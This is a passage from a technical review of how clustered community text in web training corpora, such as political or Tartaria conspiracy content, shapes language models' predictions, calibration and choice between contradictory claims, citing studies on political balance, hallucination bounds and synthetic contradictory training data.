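Text extraction usually keeps the words of a link but drops its address. It also tends to lose the layout that showed which comment replied to which. Author names and dates survive only if they are part of the text itself. Some corpora, including FineWeb-Edu, store each page's web address separately, so researchers can trace documents back to their sites, but models normally train on the text alone. The Pile, another widely used corpus, does not record addresses.

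Badoni and colleagues observe that developers filter, deduplicate and sample documents one at a time, as if each were independent. Developers then mix the web text with other sources and shuffle it, so two pages from the same site rarely appear together. A model trained on the 102 .news sites would therefore have no links or ownership records to connect them. Deduplication would remove some of the copied articles, but the rest would look like the work of many separate publishers. Researchers have tried to restore some of this information. *LinkBERT* (2022), for example, used hyperlinks between Wikipedia articles and citations between academic papers to bring related documents together in training.

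The language that members of a community share survives crawling and filtering. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took five million FineWeb sentences from each of three groups of sites, with left-wing, right-wing and mixed audiences, and looked for words that appeared together more often in the partisan text. "Immigrant" tended to appear with "Republicans" and "detention" in the left-wing group, and with "illegal" and "Trump" in the right-wing group. "Transgender" appeared with "rights" on the left and with "children" and "school" on the right. Names, and claims that few outsiders make, can also identify a community. For example, a model could learn from a few hundred scattered posts about Tartaria that "mud flood" and "old-world builders" go together, even if it never saw a link between the posts.

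### Political proportions in finished corpora

Ceron and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of a group's share in several corpora. The current version covers three families of open models, chosen because their training data do not overlap. OLMo 3 was trained first on a broad corpus, Dolma 3, and then on a more selective one, Dolmino 3. Falcon2-11B was trained on RefinedWeb, and Pythia-12B on the Pile. Ceron and colleagues also examined two sets of post-training data for OLMo 3, one of example conversations (SFT3) and one of preferred and rejected answers (DPO3). They used random samples, which in the early version contained 193,000 to 314,000 documents per dataset.

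Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model chose a side, that side became the label, and if they chose opposite sides, Gemma's answer counted. The combined classifier's recall, the share of documents of a given kind that it correctly identifies, was 0.67 on American news articles and 0.85 on documents from the corpora. Its most common error was labelling left-leaning documents as neutral. On the news articles, Qwen by itself identified 51% of the left-leaning ones and 73% of the right-leaning ones. The classifier may therefore have undercounted left-leaning text.

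On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents had a political leaning. The pretraining corpora had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The ratio was about 4.5 in the post-training dataset DPO3 and 6.3 in the post-training dataset SFT3.

Ceron and colleagues checked the pretraining result by counting documents from news outlets whose political leaning they already knew. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of these documents, depending on the corpus. This adds little independent support, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were left-leaning and the check covered only documents that the classifier had already labeled left or right.

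Language models then judged whether each political document supported or opposed eight policies, including environmental protection, limits on migration and free-market economics. The balance of support and opposition was similar across the pretraining corpora. In the Pile, for example, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, compared with 839 and 217 in RefinedWeb. Across the eight policies, the correlation between pairs of corpora averaged 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. But on foreign policy and free markets, the stances in Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 were roughly twice as strong as those in the other two corpora. The choice of filters therefore seems to have had little effect on which side of each issue a corpus favoured, though it may have affected how strongly the corpus favoured it.

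The results of *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), an analysis of C4, partly match this. The study used a language model to judge 15 political topics from the viewpoints of several invented personas. C4 leaned left on social questions such as gender equality, gay rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economics. But Ceron and colleagues found that documents opposing free-market policies outnumbered those in favour by more than two to one in every pretraining corpus. The choice of topics might explain the difference, since the C4 study used keywords for narrow subjects and Ceron and colleagues used broad policy areas.

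### Do models take on the stances in their data?

Ceron and colleagues also asked the models for their positions on the eight policies and compared the answers with the training data. The average correlation was 0.88.

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT3 | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
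| OLMo 3 after DPO | DPO3 | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | DPO3 | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Each correlation is based on only eight points, so the intervals are wide. Pythia's interval includes zero, partly because the model gave many unusable answers. Five of the seven rows come from the OLMo 3 family, so the average of 0.88 represents closer to three separate results than seven.

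The wording of the policies also pushes the correlation up. Support is the left-wing position on four of them, such as environmental protection, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as limits on migration. If a corpus scores +0.5 wherever support is left-wing and −0.5 wherever it is right-wing, and a model scores +0.2 and −0.2, their correlation is exactly 1, even though they share only a general leaning to the left. To test whether models follow their data issue by issue, the researchers could score every policy so that a positive number always means the left-wing position, and then recalculate the correlation.

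The result also doesn't show that a model follows its own training corpus in particular. Across the eight policies, the correlation between RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 is 0.956. If Falcon2's correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.88, its correlation with Dolma 3, which it did not train on, must be at least 0.70. The corpora are too similar for this comparison to separate their influences.

Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations are not evidence of cause. The C4 study goes somewhat further. It included fine-tuning, which is further training on selected text, and concluded that bias in a corpus can carry over into a model's answers. The answers in both studies are mostly opinions about policy. The question of whether a government should limit migration has no correct answer against which to check a model's confidence, so neither study can show that a community's text makes a model wrong about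 facts or too sure of itself.

### The missing measurement

These studies measure how much text each side contributes, which is different from homophily. In the two-group network used to introduce assortativity, group A had 65% of the links and group B had 35%, a ratio of 1.86 to 1, which is within the range that Ceron and colleagues found for pretraining documents. Assortativity there was 0.78, but it would have been zero if everyone had linked at random with the same shares. Two closed communities and one mixed conversation can therefore have the same left-to-right ratio. Studies that count text from Chinese state media in the multilingual corpus CulturaX have the same limitation.

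A search of the literature found no study that measures homophily inside a web training corpus, though one may exist. *The Community Archive* (2026) compares who follows whom on X with how similar the users' posts are, but it is a collection of social media posts with its network intact. *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that trained models tend to have similar amounts of knowledge about entities that are neighbours in a database of facts. Badoni and colleagues came closest by using web addresses to match about 95% of a corpus's documents to hosts in Common Crawl's link graph, which had 13.9 million hosts and 439.6 million links. But they calculated how central each host was, not whether similar hosts linked to one another.

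Most of what such a measurement needs is already available. Researchers could add reliability ratings to the matched hosts, weight each host by the number of tokens it contributes, and calculate assortativity before and after each filter. They would also have to test the text itself, because the model isn't trained on the links. For example, they could hide the web addresses and check how often a classifier could tell from the wording alone whether two documents came from the same community. If it did no better than chance on the finished corpus, the text would give the model little information about which community a document came from, even if that community's websites had been closely linked.

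## How next-word training turns clustered text into confidence

If the wording of a text suggests which community wrote it, a model can use this to predict what comes next. Pretraining rewards it for doing so, whether or not the community is right.

### What the training loss rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model to minimize its average cross-entropy loss. At each point in the text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

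Suppose 1,000 documents discuss who built the palaces of the 1915 fair. Of these, 865 credit the fair's builders and 135 credit the Tartarian Empire, and for simplicity each answer is a single token. A model that gives the builders a probability of 0.865 has an average loss of 0.396 on these answers, using natural logarithms. A model that gives them 0.99 is closer to the truth, but its loss is 0.630 because it gives the answer in the 135 Tartarian documents a probability of only 0.01. The loss is lowest at 0.865 because cross-entropy loss is minimized when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text in the corpus.

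When the text comes from several communities, those frequencies are a weighted average:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over g of P(g | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, g)

Here P(g | prompt) is the probability that a text with this beginning comes from community g, and P(answer | prompt, g) is how often that community continues it with this answer. The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

P(g | prompt) is proportional to P(g) × P(prompt | g)

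Neither line mentions whether the answer is true. Truth affects the prediction only so far as it affects what people write.

Language models are often described as learning to sort authors into groups, though developers don't program them to do so. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, represents a model's output as a mixture with one component for each author or demographic group. It also describes a proof that, under some technical conditions, a long enough prompt can make a model behave like any one component.

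Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, derive the same kind of formula for artificial languages instead of communities. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on sequences from random generators, with a new generator for each sequence, so the model could lower its loss only by inferring from the text so far what kind of generator had produced it. They then froze its parameters and gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages, though it had never seen any human language. Its predictions improved from 8 bits per byte, which is no better than chance, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes. Language models can evidently learn this kind of inference, but a one-line question about palaces contains far fewer clues than a million bytes of Chinese.

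### Two communities and one phrase

The 865 documents in the example could come from two communities. Community A has 900 documents, 95% of which give the true answer. Community B has 100, of which 10% do. A neutral prompt, one that both communities are equally likely to write, gives the true answer a probability of

(0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.10) = 0.865

Now suppose the prompt includes the phrase "old-world builders", which appears in 2% of A's documents and 60% of B's. That makes 18 documents from A and 60 from B, so the weight of B rises from 0.10 to 60/78, or 0.77. If writers who use the phrase give the same answers as the rest of their community, the true answer now has a probability of

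(0.23 × 0.95) + (0.77 × 0.10) = 0.30

The model's top answer is now the Tartarian Empire, with a confidence of 0.70. The phrase carries no evidence about the palaces, only about who is likely to be writing. A second phrase with the same frequencies, used independently of the first within each community, would have a further effect:

| Prompt | Weight of B | Probability of the true answer | Top answer |
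|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.865 | The fair's builders |
| One of B's phrases | 0.77 | 0.30 | The Tartarian Empire |
| Two of B's phrases | 0.99 | 0.11 | The Tartarian Empire |

More phrases could not push the probability below 0.10, the rate at which B itself gives the true answer.

The same arithmetic can improve a model's answers. Suppose B were the specialists in medieval coinage, and most other writers repeated an old mistake about a coin. The model would give the specialists' answer a probability of 0.135 after a neutral prompt, and 0.70 after a prompt that included one phrase of their jargon.

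Copying also changes the result, because the loss includes every copy as another document to predict. If members of B repost one Tartarian document 100 times, the neutral probability of the true answer falls from 0.865 to 865/1,100, or 0.79.

Posts on other subjects do not change this ideal predictor's answer about the palaces. Suppose B instead adds 900 such posts. Its share of the corpus rises from 10% to 53%, but only a tenth of its posts now discuss the palaces. P(B) rises while P(prompt | B) falls, and the weights for a question about the palaces stay at nine to one. If unrelated posts do change a real model's answer, the model must depart from the ideal in some way, such as by generalising from one subject to another.

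### Calibrated to the corpus, wrong about the world

The model in the example is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text. When a prompt contains one of B's phrases, the model gives the Tartarian answer 70% of the time, which is also how often the documents give it.

But calibration about the world has to be measured against the facts. Suppose 100 questions follow the same pattern, with A mostly giving the true answer and B mostly giving the same false one. On neutral prompts, the model's top answer is always right but its confidence is 0.865, so it is underconfident and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.135. When each prompt includes one of B's phrases, the top answer is always wrong and the model's confidence is 0.70, so its ECE is 0.70.

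Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a 2022 survey of American adults to imagine a model that is asked the shape of the Earth and answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time and "not sure" otherwise. This model would match public opinion, but it would also tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. They argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth a 10% chance just because 10% of people believe in it.

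Text is also a poor guide to how common things are, because people tend to write about what is unusual. Wagner and Abend cite research in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A corpus can therefore give a false impression even when its writers are honest and well informed.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that an assessment of calibration has to specify what the model's probabilities should match. Survey percentages are the right target if a user asks what Americans believe about the Earth, but not if the user asks what shape the Earth is. The ideal predictor matches the corpus in both cases.

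### Why base models are often well calibrated anyway

Despite this, base models often do well on tests of factual calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group 50 replies to each question by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and measure confidence by how much the replies agree. A model is calibrated over meanings if this confidence matches its accuracy.

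Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to questions with two possible answers, but only 60% of its answers are right. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn. To make the adjustment, the model has to change the probability of its first word, before it has written an answer. It must therefore be able to estimate from the question alone how its answers would divide among different meanings, though it needn't know which answer is right.

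The theory therefore predicts two cases in which calibration may fail. Reinforcement learning rewards individual answers instead of minimising cross-entropy loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, may also break calibration, since the model often can't predict its final answer until it has written them out.

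Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one model family, calibration was still fairly good after training on example responses but much worse after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

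On the mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of their replies. In a test on one set of these problems, models that could more easily learn to predict the spread of their own answers from the question were better calibrated, as the theory implies.

These results don't show that base models are calibrated on the claims of an echo chamber. The theory applies only when the test questions resemble the training text and the correct answers are the ones that text would give. For ordinary trivia, the most common answer in the corpus is usually true, so a model calibrated to the corpus looks calibrated about the world. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a different result on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, though they didn't test this. A question about who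 built the palaces, asked in the language of the Tartaria forum, would have the same problem.

Chat format may also affect confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) observes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in chat format, which makes it hard to separate the effects of format and training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Researchers who compare a model's confidence in two communities' claims should therefore attribute both claims to the same speaker, either the model or the user.

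### Errors that models invent and errors they repeat

The best-known theory of why models make false statements concerns a different kind of error. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, assume a corpus with no false statements at all. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. Under certain conditions, and with a probability of at least 99%, they prove that

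hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of documents, each with at most one fact, and the share of facts seen once is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n.

The reasoning uses the Good-Turing estimate, an old statistical result. If 20% of the facts in a sample appear only once, then about 20% of the facts in further text will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to give a total of about 20% probability to statements outside its training data. But the training data doesn't show which of those statements are true, and far more of them are false. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the training data has 100 million documents, and there are a billion false statements for every true one, the model must hallucinate at least 19.9% of the time.

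The bound is much weaker when there are few possible wrong answers. A person has one birthday and 364 other possible dates, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound no longer guarantees that a model will make errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that handles this case and also accounts for prompts and for "I don't know" replies. With the same 100 million examples and 20% of facts seen once, this version gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for birthdays.

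They derive this from a more general link between producing statements and judging them. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from small corrections, a model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements. One correction, for miscalibration, should be small after pretraining because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss, much as in the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues.

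In experiments, the relationship is less exact than the formula. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the strength of the relationship varies considerably with the model's type and capacity and with the data. Das and Srivastava (2026, *Innovation*) prove under similar assumptions that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination as long as a model still gives some probability to statements it hasn't seen.

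Calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem means agreement with the distribution of text. Das and Srivastava point out that the framework has no separate notion of truth, since it defines a fact as any statement that the source of the corpus can produce. By that definition, a model trained on the Tartaria forum is not hallucinating when it says the empire built the palaces.

Under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", Kalai and colleagues note that base models can reproduce errors already in the corpus, but they consider the point too obvious to need a formal treatment. They assume clean data in their theorems and expect higher error rates without it. They also cite evidence that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. An assistant may therefore reject the Tartarian answer even if its base model often gives it.

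Repetition reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Models tend to invent details about facts that appear only once in their training data, but they seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many documents mention it. The more often people in an echo chamber repeat a false claim, the more likely a model is to produce it.

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the overconfidence that remains after post-training on how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, which is nine points at t = 0.9.

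This would discourage wild guesses, but it wouldn't correct the ideal predictor in the two-community example, because reporting uncertainty honestly helps only if the uncertainty is related to the facts. At t = 0.9, that predictor would decline to answer both prompts, including the neutral one, which it would have got right. At t = 0.6, it would answer both and get one wrong.

### Should token probabilities count as beliefs?

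So far, we have treated the probability of an answer as the model's confidence that it is true. Keeling and Street (2024) doubt that this is legitimate in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. A token probability applies to a string of text, while a credence, or degree of belief, applies to a proposition. They look for a rule that would convert token probabilities into credences.

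Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The probability of "Yes" is too narrow a measure of the model's confidence, because the model could also reply "sure" or "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to agree doesn't solve the problem, since some probability goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle". Counting only the words that mean yes or no leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". *Are language models rational?* (2024) also rejects the simplest way of turning token probabilities into credences.

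Keeling and Street add that users can change how often a model's answers agree by adjusting settings such as temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. In the two-community example with one phrase, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the frequency of the Tartarian answer from 70% to 85% without changing the model. They suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from every possible token, but even then they see no established reason why the frequencies should measure belief. They conclude that language models may well have credences but current methods may not detect them.

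Wagner and Abend raise a different objection, which applies mainly to models trained to answer questions. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best way to predict each toss is to say "heads" every time. A model that does this gives "heads" a probability of 1, but this doesn't mean it estimates the chance of heads as 1. On this view, many studies that report overconfidence have compared two numbers that were never supposed to match. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability instead, though they accept that current models often do this badly. Some evidence supports separating stated probabilities from token probabilities. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models could correctly state the bias of a coin described in the prompt, but their token probabilities for heads and tails didn't match it.

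Smolin and Wilder offer the best reply. Their statistical model used a single hidden number to predict capable models' answers to held-back prompts. That number was also useful for types of decision and subject areas that they had left out of the fitting, and adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number, particularly in the most capable models, which supports Wagner and Abend's recommendation. Nakkiran and colleagues also answer part of the objection about wording, because they group replies by meaning before calculating confidence.

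We can reasonably treat a base model's token probability as a prediction about text, which is all the mixture formula requires. Keeling and Street object that these probabilities change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. The formula predicts this, because different kinds of author can word the same question differently. But the model's belief about the palaces depends on its answers across many wordings, so neither 0.865 nor 0.30 alone is that belief. Asking for a percentage doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because a base model also predicts the percentage as text, and a community's habits of expression could influence that prediction.

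### How real models differ from the ideal

The formula describes a model that has learned every frequency in its corpus, which no real model can do. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-family models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion-parameter model could hold 450 megabytes, while a trillion-token corpus takes up several terabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia.

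A model with limited capacity may learn almost nothing from a small source, even one rich in facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares training to packing a knapsack, in which capacity goes to whatever lowers the model's loss most. Learning from the small source begins abruptly once its share of the training mixture passes a critical level, which depends on the size of the model.

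The formula gives every community some influence in proportion to its text, but a small model might learn none of a tiny community's obscure claims, even if a larger model trained on the same corpus learned them well. A claim the community repeats constantly would be easier to learn, because one stored fact would help predict many documents.

A model also has to detect a community's vocabulary before that vocabulary can affect its answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of old trigram models, which predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't use a pronoun from earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". It also couldn't use the phrase "old-world builders" from a few words back, so its answer would stay close to the average for the whole corpus. A better predictor would use the phrase to give the Tartarian answer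 more probability, so improvements in prediction can make the wording effect larger.

Real models also depart from the ideal predictor because they generalise. Most user questions don't appear word for word in the corpus, so the model has to extrapolate from similar text. Posts about other supposedly Tartarian buildings could then affect its answer about San Francisco, which would produce the volume effect that the ideal predictor lacks. Generalisation can also favour the truth. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model can learn the rule behind facts such as 572 < 120,523, and they see no statistical reason for it to hallucinate about such facts. A false claim that breaks a well-learned rule may be harder to learn than one that stands alone, and experiments with contradictory training data can test this.

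Reasoning before answering can bring in knowledge that an immediate answer doesn't use. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. A model that reasoned about the palaces might similarly use the fact that they were made of plaster and chicken wire to infer that they were never meant to last.

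However, the model also predicts each new sentence from the reasoning it has already written. If the model starts by discussing mud floods, the formula gives community B even more weight. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, then split each run into separate continuations and measured the beliefs in each. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so a model's confidence before it reasons may be a poor guide to its confidence afterwards.

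## Which of two contradictory claims a model learns

An ideal predictor would repeat two contradictory claims in proportion to how often each one follows similar text. Real models generalise from their training data, so they might favour one claim even if the corpus contains both equally often. The favoured claim might be the true one, the one that follows a consistent rule, or the one whose source agrees with other text. Researchers have tested these possibilities by adding contradictory claims to training data and checking which ones the model favours.

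### Correct answers against random and coherent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. The two versions had the same wording and format, so only the solutions could lead a model to favour the right one.

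In some corpora, each wrong solution contained a random slip, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In others, the wrong solutions to a given type of problem all followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. These errors are coherent, because anyone who knew the rule could predict every wrong answer.

Krestnikov scored each model by the share of probability it gave to the correct solution:

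share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every error the generator could make)

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its corpus scores 50%, however many errors are possible. Earlier studies, and the first version of Krestnikov's paper, used pairwise scoring, which compares the correct answer with a single false one. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions to a problem are wrong but can't predict which of ten possible errors will appear. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct answer wins each pairwise comparison by ten to one, even though the ten errors together are as probable as the correct answer.

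| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pairwise wins, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability, nine points above chance. Pairwise scoring put them 37 points above chance. The smaller models showed no preference for the truth, but the formula underrates small models because they assign some probability to answers that never appeared. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained on a similar corpus with no errors scored only 64.1%, when it should have scored 100%. In a second corpus, built differently, the correct solutions' share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and rose to 59.4% at 86 million. The preference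 for truth over random error therefore seems real but modest, and it's unclear how large a model must be to show it.

The models showed no preference for the truth over the single false rule at any size. The scores fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. They stayed close to 50% in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. Krestnikov also changed the names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that "Paris" always became "Tokyo" and "France" always became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text ranked the true paragraph higher 46% to 49% of the time.

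One exception was a false rule that added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. With this rule, models assigned the correct solutions between 55.6% and 63.0% of the probability, depending on model size. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so we can't say that models never favour the truth over a consistent falsehood.

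Consistency with other facts may also matter. In another experiment, Krestnikov added steps that checked the false rule's results against another area of mathematics. The correct answer then won between 60.5% and 70.9% of comparisons, up from about 50%. These are pairwise scores and may exaggerate the effect. If the effect is real, a false claim may be harder to learn when it has to fit with many other things the model knows. A bare statement that Tartarians built the palaces might then be easier to learn than a detailed account, which has to explain the plaster and chicken wire.

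### Compression and predictability

Krestnikov's experiments began from the fact that predicting a text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. To compress a corpus, a model has to store each random error separately, but it can store a false rule once and use it everywhere. This might explain why the models favoured the truth only when the errors were random.

If compression explains which claim a model learns, the model should give a more complicated false rule less probability relative to the truth, because that rule takes more space to store. Krestnikov tested false rules that required 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so it didn't rise with complexity. Another experiment assigned one of several false rules to each problem at random. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise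 score from 47% to 79%, but the correct share stayed at 48%. Krestnikov withdrew the earlier claim that these experiments showed an effect of compression, and now treats compression as the motivation for the work, not a demonstrated mechanism.

Correct answers had a smaller share of the probability when a model could predict which error would appear. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, their share was about 55% to 57% when the errors were random. It fell to about 43% to 45% when Krestnikov let the last digit of one number in the problem determine which of ten errors appeared, which is a pattern a model can learn. The models still preferred the correct answer to the error that the digit selected, giving it at least 63% of the probability when the two were compared directly. The models may also have learned the arithmetic less well, because the two corpora contained different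 problems.

### Majorities and split votes

When solutions based on one false rule outnumbered the correct ones, the models usually favored the false answer. A 3.5-million-parameter model ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions in its corpus were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. Random errors had less influence. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, although only 20% of the solutions were correct.

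Random errors also split probability among several wrong answers. This makes pairwise scoring a poor measure of preference, but it can change which answer a model gives when it has to choose one. Suppose 40% of the documents about the palaces correctly credit the fair's builders and 60% are wrong. If the wrong documents name six different builders equally often, each gets 10%, and a model that copies the frequencies still gives the right answer, with 40% confidence. If they all name the Tartarian Empire, the model gives that wrong answer with 60% confidence. An echo chamber can therefore affect a model's top answer more than the same number of people making unrelated mistakes, even if training doesn't favor consistent claims.

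Krestnikov's test of written answers fits this. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. Split votes may explain part of the difference.

In ordinary pretraining, frequency also strongly predicts whether a model learns a fact at all. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed an earlier OLMo model through its training. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93. However, *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone didn't determine which facts a model learned or forgot. When a fact first appeared in training and how the text referred to the people or things involved may also have mattered. These results concern facts in general, not contradictory claims,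 so they don't show how a model chooses between two well-known answers.

### Style and agreement with other text

The false solutions in Krestnikov's corpora looked like the correct ones, but on the web a claim's style often hints at its source. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model uses such hints. They invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They then wrote contradictory biographies of each person in two styles, with five wordings of each version. After fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B on both versions, they checked which facts it assigned a higher probability.

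Because the people didn't exist, neither version of a fact was true, and the model had not seen either one before. It favoured facts from newspaper-style biographies over those from social-media-style biographies in 60.7% of comparisons, and over those from novel-style biographies in 63.9%. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It favoured facts from well-spelled text over those from poorly spelled text in 59.5% of comparisons. Krestnikov's objection to pairwise scores doesn't apply here, because each side had exactly one version of every fact.

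The preference varied widely by type of fact. Newspapers beat novels in 80.1% of comparisons of birth dates, but only 55.0% of comparisons of employers. Newspapers still won 64.8% of the time when the test statements were written like a novel, so the style of the test doesn't explain the preference. The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in three other models, two of them Chinese, at rates from 57.2% to 77.3%. Within the Pythia family, it was stronger in larger models.

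Li and colleagues suspected that newspapers have this advantage because they usually agree with the rest of a model's training text. To test this, they created biographies that each began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from group A or group B. For some people, they added biographies that named no newspaper, and varied how many of these agreed with each group. For everyone else, the corpus contained just one biography from each group. If the model favoured group A's facts about these other people, that preference must have come from what it learned from the biographies of the first set.

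The model had almost no preference between the two groups when the unlabelled text supported them equally. As more of that text agreed with group A, the model increasingly favoured group A's facts about the other people too. The same happened when the groups differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. The model's preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when both styles had equal support, and reversed when novels had nine times as much support as newspapers.

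A model can give a source's claims more weight because the source agrees with other text, even if that text is false. A Tartaria conspiracy theorist who gives the correct dates and addresses of old buildings might therefore make a model more likely to believe their claims about who built them. However, Li and colleagues only fine-tuned models on synthetic biographies, so their results can't show that the same process produces the preferences a model acquires in pretraining.

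### Sources with a track record

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, had earlier found a similar effect with two named sources. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave contradictory accounts of each. For 40 of the chatbots, the corpus also contained unsourced descriptions, each agreeing with one of the outlets. They then asked the model about the other 20.

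| Unlabelled descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews had been right about three quarters of the chatbots, the model gave TechNews's version for 92% of the new ones. Always choosing the more reliable outlet is a good way to get the most answers right, but a well-calibrated model would be only about 75% confident in each answer. Berglund and colleagues counted matching answers and didn't report the model's confidence, so we can't tell whether it became overconfident. The task also required only recall. When they tried to get a model to behave the way the reliable outlet said the chatbot would, the early results were inconclusive.

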